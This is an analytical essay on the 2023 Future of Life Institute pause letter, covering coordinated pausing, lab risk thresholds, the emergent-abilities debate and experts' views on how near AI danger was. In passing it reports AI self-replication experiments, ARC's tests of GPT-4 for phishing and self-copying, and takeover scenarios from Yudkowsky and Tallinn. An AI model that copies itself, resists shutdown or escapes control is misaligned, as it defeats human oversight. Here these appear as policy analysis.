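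The reassurance did not last in any case. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported successful self-copying, one part of ARC's goal, in its own tests of thirty models from eight families. To survive without people, a model would also have to earn money and avoid being shut down.

### Pausing only when a model fails

If tests can reveal danger, labs could pause when a model fails one, instead of choosing a model in advance as the limit. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out such a scheme. Developers would test each frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research.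 Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same. They would all resume only after they had studied the dangerous ability, added safeguards and met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire a single auditor to test all their models and notify the other developers if one failed. Governments could also require the tests and pauses. The two researchers cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities.

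But Alaga and Schuett left open what test result would count as failing. If the bar for a pause were too low, labs would stop for minor problems, and if it were too high, they would miss a dangerous model. An agreement between competitors to stop work could also break antitrust law. And many of the tests did not exist yet. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of evaluations for power-seeking and of efforts to build tests for deception and manipulation. For software exploitation and weapons, they knew only of the expert probing that OpenAI had arranged for GPT-4.

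Under this scheme, labs would probably not have paused in March 2023, because ARC had found no dangerous abilities in the versions of GPT-4 and Claude that it tested. People who trust the tests can therefore object that FLI wanted to stop the labs without a sign of danger. Those who share Mowshowitz's doubts can reply that testing a finished model is too late, because the lab has already built what it was supposed to avoid. Barnes's small steps would reduce that problem, but only if each test is good enough to reveal the danger.

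The Future of Life Institute wanted tests as well as a pause. In its April paper, it recommended that independent auditors certify powerful systems before release. It also recommended that governments give developers access to large amounts of computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment, so that the first check would come before training.

OpenAI later adopted a similar rule, for its own models only. According to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. This kind of rule applies to models of any size, without anyone having to decide what "more powerful than GPT-4" means.

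In April 2025 OpenAI revised these rules, which it calls its Preparedness Framework, and kept only the top two levels, high and critical. Under the revised rules, OpenAI must add safeguards to a model that reaches the high level, and can release it once it judges them sufficient.

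## Did emergent abilities make the next model unpredictable?

ARC could test only models that OpenAI had already trained, but FLI was worried about models that did not exist yet. In its letter, FLI asked labs to step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

Language models in 2023 could fairly be described as black boxes, systems whose inner workings people cannot read. Bowman (2023) reported in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using. Samuel Bowman, who worked at New York University and at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, was summarising views that he thought were common among the people building these models. Labs had to discover a model's abilities by trying it out, since nobody could read them from its parameters.

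"Emergent" means that a larger model may gain abilities its smaller predecessors lacked, and "unpredictable" means that nobody can tell beforehand which abilities will appear or at what size. If abilities do emerge unpredictably, a lab starting a training run cannot prepare safeguards for everything the finished model will be able to do.

### What counts as an emergent ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei of Google and his co-authors, defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Researchers mostly use this definition, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. Wei and his co-authors concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. As training compute increases, performance stays near the level of random guessing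 until some scale, then climbs well above it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes three-digit addition and subtraction among its examples. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and the score began to rise at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, but Google's PaLM did better than guessing at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 540 billion parameters.

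When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a differently built model of similar size. That guess proved wrong when PaLM succeeded without such a change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

Wei and colleagues expected more abilities to emerge. They called dozens of BIG-bench tasks prime candidates for future emergence because even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still did no better than chance on them. They also warned that risks such as inadvertent deception and harmful content could emerge in the same way. This warning was conjecture about future models, since the jumps they had measured were in harmless skills such as arithmetic.

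### Why loss is easier to forecast than skills

The labs' scaling curves predict a model's loss, its average error in guessing the next token. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out that this average can fall smoothly while a single skill appears abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a particular day.

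A model can master a skill without a visible change in its average loss, because any one skill accounts for a tiny part of the text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss then falls by 0.00005, which is too little to notice on the curve.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected three cases in which scores rose sharply as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. Versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent on the MMLU questions, where guessing would score 25, while the full 280-billion model scored 60. A family of Google models rose from 6 to 13 per cent on a programming test between 68 and 138 billion parameters,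 after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

The programming result is a modest gain. In the addition case, there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the figures don't show whether accuracy jumped at some point in that range or rose steadily. But a lab training its next model usually takes a step of about that size, so it would be surprised by the result either way.

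Bowman compared investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the lab can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can't say which. He added that people often underestimate how much they will get. In summer 2021 a competition asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on two tasks in each of the next four years. By summer 2022 the best scores were already well above the forecast for 2024. With only two tasks, this is thin evidence about forecasting in general.

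He also described surprises that come after training. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt seems to have been discovered only once the model was finished. Several months after the public began using it, researchers found that it could solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning. GPT-4 could have had undiscovered abilities in March 2023, whether or not anyone trained a successor. A pause would have given researchers time to look for them, but would not have made GPT-4 any less likely to have them.

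### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI put a lot of effort into prediction, partly because a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings. It arrived at its accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss by fitting the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to small models trained in the same way. C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that the fit supplies, with c standing for the error that no amount of compute would remove. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and tested it on a body of its own computer code that was not in the training data.

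OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of small Python programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a task is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) shrinks roughly as αC⁻ᵏ, where C is compute and α and k are positive constants, so pass rates move towards 100 per cent as compute grows. The company sorted the tasks into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's results before its training had finished. The predictions were close for all the groups except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

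This method only works for skills that small models already have in a weak form. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and used only those that every model could solve at least once given enough attempts. If the small models never succeed at a task, there is nothing to extrapolate from, which is the situation that worried FLI.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The right answer depends on the odds, but the question also includes the bet's outcome. In a series of OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on this task than the smaller ones. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did well.

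OpenAI published these forecasts after the training run, and its charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders could not use them to predict the next model. The forecasts covered next-word prediction and writing short programs, neither of which measures whether a model can run a phishing campaign or copy itself to a new server. OpenAI wrote that predicting abilities was important for safety and that it planned to register predictions before future large runs began.

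### Are the jumps in the models or in the marking?

Three Stanford computer scientists, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. They posted the paper on 28 April 2023, five weeks after the date on the letter.

They began with the smooth loss curve. If the loss on each token falls steadily as models grow, then the probability p of getting a single token right rises steadily too. Now suppose that a task needs an answer L tokens long and gives credit only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent of one another, the chance of a correct answer is

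accuracy ≈ pᴸ.

With ten tokens, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises gradually. The last column stays near zero as per-token accuracy improves from 0.50 to 0.70, then rises steeply. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 adds one and a half correct tokens on average but multiplies the number of fully correct answers by more than five. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model at 0.50 gets only about one answer in a thousand right and will usually score zero on 100 questions.

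Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem even when the answer is a single letter. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.45 and the only other option 0.55 scores nothing. A slightly better model that gives the right option 0.55 gets full marks. The Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probability and the truth, would fall only from 0.30 to 0.20.

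Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 and its relatives, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the tokens a model got wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the abilities Wei had labelled emergent in BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The apparent jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers switched from marking the chosen option to the Brier score. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

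*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quoted the passage about emergent capabilities from FLI's letter and suggested that people could stop worrying about them. Rylan Schaeffer told the institute that if AGI arrives, "we should be able to see it coming".

The paper is more cautious. Its three authors wrote that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have any. They also could not run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so they could not test PaLM's jump on Word in Context themselves. Wei's group had already considered the marking problem in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would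 rise sharply.

### Why the harsh measure may be the one that matters

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind agree that better measurement should make performance more predictable. But they doubt that anyone can reliably use the smoother measure to predict the all-or-nothing result, which is usually what people ultimately care about because it determines whether a model is useful. They also suspect that researchers may only work out which smooth measure would have given warning after they have seen the jump.

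This seems right for dangerous abilities in particular. The tasks ARC gave GPT-4 had many steps that depended on each other. A phishing campaign, for example, fails if the email goes out before the website exists. If a model gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time, it completes about 11 per cent of its campaigns. At 95 per cent, it completes about 60 per cent. Real figures would differ, since a model can notice a mistake and try again. But steady improvement on each step could still take models from almost always failing to usually succeeding in a single scale-up. A lab could see this change approaching if it measured each step, but not if it recorded only completed campaigns.

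Berti and colleagues raise a related objection about arithmetic. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A measure that scores this as nearly right reflects how similar the digits look, not whether the model can add. They also think Schaeffer's group set the threshold for a jump too high in part of its BIG-bench analysis, where the "emergence score" had to exceed 100. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get an emergence score of only 8.5. This objection doesn't affect the finding about the two all-or-nothing measures, which relies on Wei's labels rather than the emergence score.

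### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Later researchers looked for jumps that would remain under better scoring methods. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU and three other tests, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then rose quickly, regardless of model size. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, this threshold remained when they scored the models by Brier score and by the probability of the correct answer.

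Labs can predict a model's loss, but they learn the loss at which an ability appears only after some model has reached it, so this method can't warn of an ability that no model has yet shown. The loss is also an imperfect guide. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, researchers trained two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. Both predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but one scored up to seven percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests because its extra training had included some English.

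Chance may also affect whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on 200 to 250 small models trained at each scale on simple tasks such as counting and adding, with only the random starting numbers changed. Near the scale at which the ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, even under a continuous measure. The probability of learning the task rose smoothly as the models got larger, but any individual model either had the ability or lacked it.

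If this holds for large models, a frontier training run is unpredictable in a precise sense, because a lab trains one such model, at enormous cost, and gets one draw from the distribution. However, the evidence comes from tiny models on artificial tasks and from partly reset versions of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so applying it to models at GPT-4's scale is a large extrapolation.

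In a 2025 study described by Berti and colleagues, however, Sun and Wang compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. The performance curves were continuous but wavered, and gains became hard to predict beyond a certain model size. Averaging over so many differently trained models could hide a jump that each family makes at its own scale, so the study is stronger evidence against a universal threshold than against surprises in one lab's next model.

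By 2026 most specialists writing about the subject had settled on a middle position. The review of research on models' inner workings in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a run in which several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real reorganisation inside the model.

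Some researchers think the dispute is about the wrong thing. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that a curve, smooth or abrupt, cannot establish emergence as physicists and biologists use the term, and that doing so would require finding a new, simpler mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour. A separate line of criticism, reviewed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attributes the supposed new skills to one general ability, learning from examples in the prompt. In one such study, models from four families showed almost no emergent abilities on 22 tasks when the prompts contained no examples.

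FLI's argument rests only on the weaker claim that labs could not say beforehand what their next model would be able to do, whoever is right about the word "emergent". That claim has held up fairly well, though forecasting has improved in places. Wu and Lo showed in 2024 that a flat total score can hide easy and hard questions moving in opposite directions, and that tracking them separately gives better predictions of when the total will rise. But their method uses past results to sort the questions, so it may be less help with an unfamiliar task. Google DeepMind researchers wrote in 2025 that one of the best ways to identify new abilities was still to release a model and watch how people used it.

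### How much this says about GPT-4

Unpredictability doesn't explain why FLI drew the line at GPT-4, because the same concern applies to every large scale-up. The emergent abilities in Wei's list appear anywhere from 8.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range of nearly 30,000-fold, and nothing in the list singles out the level that GPT-4 had reached. When Ganguli and colleagues published their warning in February 2022, with GPT-3 and Gopher as their main examples, someone could have used the same argument to demand a pause at GPT-3. The argument would also have applied after a six-month pause at GPT-4, unless researchers had learned to forecast new abilities by then, which they have not fully managed in more than three years.

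A lab that kept its next model smaller than GPT-4 would have been within the terms of the pause, but could still have been surprised by what the model could do. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, while a version of PaLM with 62 billion did better than chance, despite using less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggested better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

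Unpredictability is a better argument for limiting the size of each step than for a pause. Several of the best-known jumps in ability are between models of very different sizes, such as the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. With more models in between, testers would have had a better chance of seeing a partial ability before a complete one. Beth Barnes of ARC Evals wanted labs to move beyond GPT-4 in limited steps. A limit on step size could apply to any model and would let labs continue slowly, whereas FLI wanted them to pause.

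A judgement about how much harm a surprise would do could tie the argument to GPT-4. Nobody was in danger when GPT-3 turned out to be able to add. A surprise of the same size would matter more in the successor to GPT-4, which could already draft realistic phishing emails and use chemistry tools to find and order compounds. Research on emergence can't establish how much more, so FLI needed a view of how close GPT-4 already was to abilities that could cause severe harm.

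## How near did supporters and critics think the danger was?

FLI gave no date or probability for dangerous AI in its letter. Many of the people who wrote, signed or criticised the letter explained their own views in the following weeks and months. Whether they supported the pause was a poor guide to how near they thought the danger was.

### What FLI's leaders expected

In its FAQ of 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it was assuming AGI was possible and "sooner than many expected". It noted that many leading AI scientists thought AGI achievable, that many commercial labs were openly trying to build it, and that no natural law prevented it. These are reasons to think AGI is possible, but not that it is near, since all of them could be true if it were fifty years away. FLI admitted that it might be wrong, but argued that the implications for society would be profound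 if it was right.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and FLI's president, was more definite when Albergotti (2023) interviewed him six months after the letter for *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said he did not know when AGI would come, but that the company leaders and senior researchers he talked to had cut their estimates from decades to two years or even one. He thought AGI was quite likely very close, because learning language and common knowledge from data might have been the biggest obstacle. He gave 2026 as the latest prediction for AGI. By July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at 2028 or later.

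He expected much stronger systems to follow quickly. The human brain does difficult work on about 20 watts, so he thought the labs were using huge amounts of hardware to make up for inefficient software. An AI better than people at AI research could find the efficient methods itself.

Tegmark compared the labs to drivers racing through thick fog towards a cliff. They race because there is a lot of money just off the edge, and each hopes to gain enough power on arrival to stop the rivals close behind. Because none of them can see the edge, the comparison supports braking early, but it doesn't establish where to brake.

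He based his short timelines largely on what other people had told him, and some of them ran companies that benefit when people believe AGI is close. He was also speaking in September, so the interview is weak evidence of what FLI expected in March.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, spoke soon after the letter, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a podcast interview published on 13 April 2023. He had worried about AI since 2009, and had invested in labs including DeepMind and Anthropic to gain some influence over them. He said the danger used to be an abstract argument about a trend that led to a cliff, but now people seemed to be "starting to see the shape of the cliff through the fog". He said this might be a mirage, and progress might level off until someone found a new approach, but he thought it more likely than not that "this is it".

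Tallinn's worry about large training runs came from the way labs develop models, which he called "summon and tame". A lab spends hundreds of millions of dollars on an experiment that summons a mind it cannot control, then examines the result and tries to tame it. He thought this worked with weak systems but might not work for very long. Later in the conversation, which FLI also released as *Jaan Tallinn on Pausing Giant AI Experiments*, he said he was fairly confident that if the world could not slow these large experiments down, "then we're just going to die". He gave no date, and he was talking about a future of unconstrained experiments rather than GPT-4's immediate successor.

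Tallinn also complained that people in the labs talked reasonably about the need to be careful and to coordinate, but never said when. FLI gave a time in its letter. According to Chace in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, FLI had previously asked for debate and changed its strategy after GPT-4's launch.

### The two scientists FLI consulted

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were both more cautious than Tallinn about what GPT-4 itself could do.

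In April, Bengio (2023) explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* why he had signed the letter. He wrote that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He argued that machines had passed "a critical threshold" because they could now pass the Turing test, meaning they could make a person believe they were talking to another human. He cited no experiment to show this.

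Bengio was therefore concerned with a line that existing models had already crossed. But he wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and that FLI had not claimed this. He thought that people with bad intentions, or people unaware of the consequences, were likely to misuse such tools and their successors in the coming years, for instance to manipulate public opinion, and that this was very dangerous.

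Bengio found it much harder to predict whether a system would do harm against its programmers' wishes, but he thought nobody could guarantee that such a system would not appear in the foreseeable future. He still wanted to weigh every risk by its size and probability, and he thought the probability became more uncertain the further away the risk was. He distanced himself from much of what people had written in support of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should count heavily in decisions now.

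Yoshua Bengio did not expect a six-month pause to be enough. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded, quotes him telling a press conference that society would need longer to find all the solutions but had to start somewhere.

Russell was also more concerned about later models than about GPT-4. According to Freethink's *How to stop runaway AI*, he did not think the current tools necessarily posed a significant threat to humanity, but he thought they had given people a sense of what AGI would be like. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes his Guardian article of 2 April 2023, in which he described GPT-4 as limited in its ability to form and carry out complex plans, which fits ARC's test results. He thought it hard to say that future releases would lack that ability.

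Russell had also asked Microsoft's Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own and was using them to choose its answers. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." On 31 May 2023, CNN (2023) quoted Russell as saying that nobody knew whether large language models reasoned or what goals they might have learned.

Russell drew a conclusion from this ignorance that did not depend on when AGI would arrive. He argued in a World Economic Forum podcast that companies should not try to build AGI unless they already knew how to keep control of it. This view doesn't require believing that the next model will be AGI, only that nobody has solved the problem of control and that the labs are heading towards AGI.

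### Yudkowsky and the thresholds nobody can see

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for about twenty years, refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for too little, although he thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none. He gave his reasons in TIME on 29 March 2023.

He thought the key issue was the point at which AI became smarter than people, not the "human-competitive" ability that FLI focused on. He expected the important thresholds to be hard to recognise and impossible to calculate in advance, so he could imagine that a lab would "cross critical lines without noticing".

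He argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about people, so a superhuman one built under present conditions would most likely pursue something else, and people would lose any conflict with it. He expected everyone on Earth to die as a result, leaving nobody to learn from the failure as engineers normally do. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long.

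Of Yudkowsky's claims, only the one about thresholds bears on how near the danger was in 2023, and it is modest. He called an unnoticed crossing "imaginable" but gave no date or probability for it. His near-certainty was about the outcome if someone built superhuman AI.

He did discuss a successor to GPT-4, but in a passage about consciousness. He thought that fifty years earlier, most people aware of these issues would have agreed that if an AI speaks fluently, claims to be self-aware and demands rights, people should stop casually owning it. He wrote that AI had already passed that line, and that ignoring it was probably correct because the models were probably imitating talk of self-awareness from their training data. But nobody could look inside them to check. He thought that if GPT-5 was as big a step above GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been above GPT-3, even "probably not self-aware" would no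 longer be justified. He argued that developers who can't tell whether they are making a self-aware being do not know what they are doing and should stop.

Yudkowsky used self-awareness as a test of how little developers understood, and predicted that they would understand still less after another step of the same size. He assumed that GPT-5 would be such a step. He was not forecasting that GPT-5 would be deadly, and he wrote in the same article that the danger he feared did not depend on whether AI was conscious.

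Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs and had no particular attachment to GPT-4 as a boundary. He wanted governments to agree to cap training compute and to lower the cap over the years as methods became more efficient. He thought countries should be willing to enforce the agreement by bombing a data centre outside it. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4's abilities led Yudkowsky to soften his earlier view that language models were not on a path to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

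### Supporting the pause without fearing GPT-5

Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that FLI had published the letter, but doubted that the next model would threaten human survival. In his response he wrote that there was little probability of being "that close", though the risk was not zero. If a system like GPT-5 did cause trouble, he expected the trouble to come from the plug-ins and other software that people would attach to it, rather than from the model's behavior during training.

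He also thought the pause would barely slow progress, because at most four organisations could train something beyond GPT-4 within six months, and they could spend the time collecting data, improving their methods and building products. OpenAI could then train a better GPT-5 than it would have trained before the pause.

He valued the practice a pause would give. Labs that had once agreed to stop together would find it easier to do it again when it mattered, and he thought an agreement that did not feel too early would come too late. He doubted that anyone would know with confidence when the labs were one step away from dangerous AI. He also thought training was the best stage to limit, because it is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, whereas anyone can build on a finished model.

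Mowshowitz records an objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worried that FLI was crying wolf. If the public heard an alarm in 2023 and nothing happened, people might ignore a later one. The two men could agree that GPT-5 would probably be harmless and still disagree about the pause, because Mowshowitz thought an early agreement would make a later one easier, while Aschenbrenner thought it would make a later warning less credible. Which effect is larger depends partly on how the labs and the public remember a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

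Other opponents thought the danger was remote or would not come from language models. The economist Robin Hanson saw little risk of AGI. Jessica Taylor, who has written on AI risk, expected that language models would not lead to AGI and thought they drew effort away from work that might. On that view, a pause could bring AGI closer. Mowshowitz disagreed with the premise but accepted the reasoning. He wrote that anyone who was almost certain that AGI was far off, or who thought language models were not speeding its arrival, probably should not support the letter.

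Some signatories thought GPT-4 was already most of the way to human-level general intelligence. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed on the first day and told Murray (2023) that systems like GPT-4 seemed to be "closing in rapidly" on the human ability to act intelligently across many tasks. He did not estimate how far they still had to go, and he wanted a moratorium mainly because of dangers nobody had foreseen.

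### What the early signatories believed

Tegmark, Tallinn and Bengio were unusually prominent, so their statements may not represent the many others who signed. To find out what the others thought, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, emailed 143 signatories, made up of the first hundred with public addresses and almost every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, most of them in late April and early May 2023. The participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

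Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the signatories they studied had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or not the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that FLI had raised. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he disagreed "with almost every line" of the letter. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

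They had signed to send a message. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, since any lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors. Others hoped that regulators would act or that the public would pay attention. Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Tegmark similarly told Albergotti that he never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down.

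The participants mostly described fears about things already happening or close to happening. These included convincing falsehoods, emotional attachment to chatbots, better phishing and voice-cloning scams, lost jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who had spent a year at OpenAI, worried most about countries turning the models into weapons. Vardi said "Doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with present dangers, but he did not say whether doomsday would come.

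James Koppel, who trains software engineers, held nearly the opposite view. He thought developing any system more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe, and argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, came closer to Yudkowsky's point about first attempts. Software developers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he thought people might have only one chance to get AI right.

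These people did share a belief that AI was moving too fast and that nobody understood the models well enough. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), compared the labs with a civil engineer who tests a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. That worry is a reason to slow down whether AGI is two years away or forty.

The study has limits, which its two authors acknowledge. They wrote it for a university course, it was not peer-reviewed, and its small sample consists of early signatories who chose to reply. They also gave no count for the "large majority" who did not expect an apocalypse. Participants read and approved how the paper represented them, which makes misquotation unlikely. The questionnaire asked only whether AGI was likely "within a lifetime", so someone expecting it in 2025 could have given the same answer as someone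 expecting it in 2060.

Despite those reservations, the study is good evidence that the many experts who signed the letter did not necessarily think GPT-4's successor would be catastrophic.

### The critics who saw the danger in the present

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had questioned GPT-4's exam results, titled their 29 March reply to FLI *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Narayanan, as quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that FLI had repeatedly raised speculative risks and ignored the version of each one that was "already harming people". He worried about people relying too much on the models, the concentration of power, the exploitation of workers and near-term security risks. He also thought that trying to contain AI was neither feasible nor useful, and would do more harm than the risks it was meant to prevent.

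Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, objected to the idea that people might lose control. In Mowshowitz's account, she replied that of course people could control ChatGPT, by not setting it up as an easily accessible source of what she called non-information. She thought the danger came from a decision companies had already made, to offer the system to everyone.

Sameer Singh, another computer scientist at Irvine, didn't sign, though he agreed with his colleagues who had that people did not understand the models well enough. He told Murray that the real danger was that the models were "misleadingly intelligent", good enough for companies to use in critical applications but less reliable than they seemed. This danger doesn't depend on a breakthrough, and it can grow as more people use the same model.

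The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered in its FAQ that people could worry about both AGI and present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, effects on workers and environmental damage among the harms that AI systems of any capacity create. It told readers who thought AGI was hype that nobody knew the upper limit of these systems, and that people could already misuse them. Its examples included a 2022 study showing that a model meant to design medicines could also design new biochemical weapons.

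Many of the signatories in the MIT study would have agreed with Narayanan's list, so supporters and critics were partly divided over what to do. A pause on training would not have affected the models already in use. If the danger is unreliable models in wide use, a more capable successor might be an improvement, as Scott Aaronson pointed out to those who had mocked GPT as unimpressive and then called it dangerous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, signed anyway. People who accept Singh's or Bender's account of the danger have more reason to limit where companies may use their existing models, and to make them prove those models are reliable enough for the job, than to pause training.

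## Why stop at GPT-4 and not earlier or later?

FLI never published an argument for drawing the line at GPT-4 rather than at a weaker or stronger model. The letter's signatories disagreed too much about timing for a shared forecast to explain the choice. FLI did give reasons for pausing, and supporters added more within days. Most of these are reasons to stop before the next large model, whichever model is the latest, and in March 2023 the latest was GPT-4.

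### What FLI left running

One practical attraction of the line was that nobody had to give up anything they were already using. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of the powerful systems already built, and in its FAQ it left existing products alone.

It is an inference that FLI put the line at GPT-4 for this purpose. A pause on training doesn't withdraw existing products, so FLI could have barred new models more powerful than GPT-3 without taking ChatGPT offline. But FLI would then have had to explain why the public could keep using GPT-4, which was above its limit. A lower line would also have applied to more labs, since Google and DeepMind had already trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

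Some readers missed the distinction anyway. The first commenter on Aaronson's post said GPT-4 made him ten times more productive and protested against shutting it down, which FLI had not proposed.

### Why training was the easiest step to restrict

Mowshowitz made the best case for restricting training, which he thought was the best stage to limit because it is so slow and expensive. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, a Meta model whose parameters had leaked. He also thought China could more easily ignore an agreement on any other step. FLI did not make this case in its letter, but it did ask governments to track large pools of computing power, which suggests it was thinking along similar lines.

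Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in a comment on Aaronson's post that it made more sense to restrict the deployment of current models first, because they might already be doing harm and because deployment is much easier to check than development. Companies that could not sell their models would also have far less reason to train new ones.

Barak and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters to itself, so a regulator could check whether it was selling access, but nobody could take back Llama's. However, Barak's proposal would not stop a lab from using a strong new model privately.

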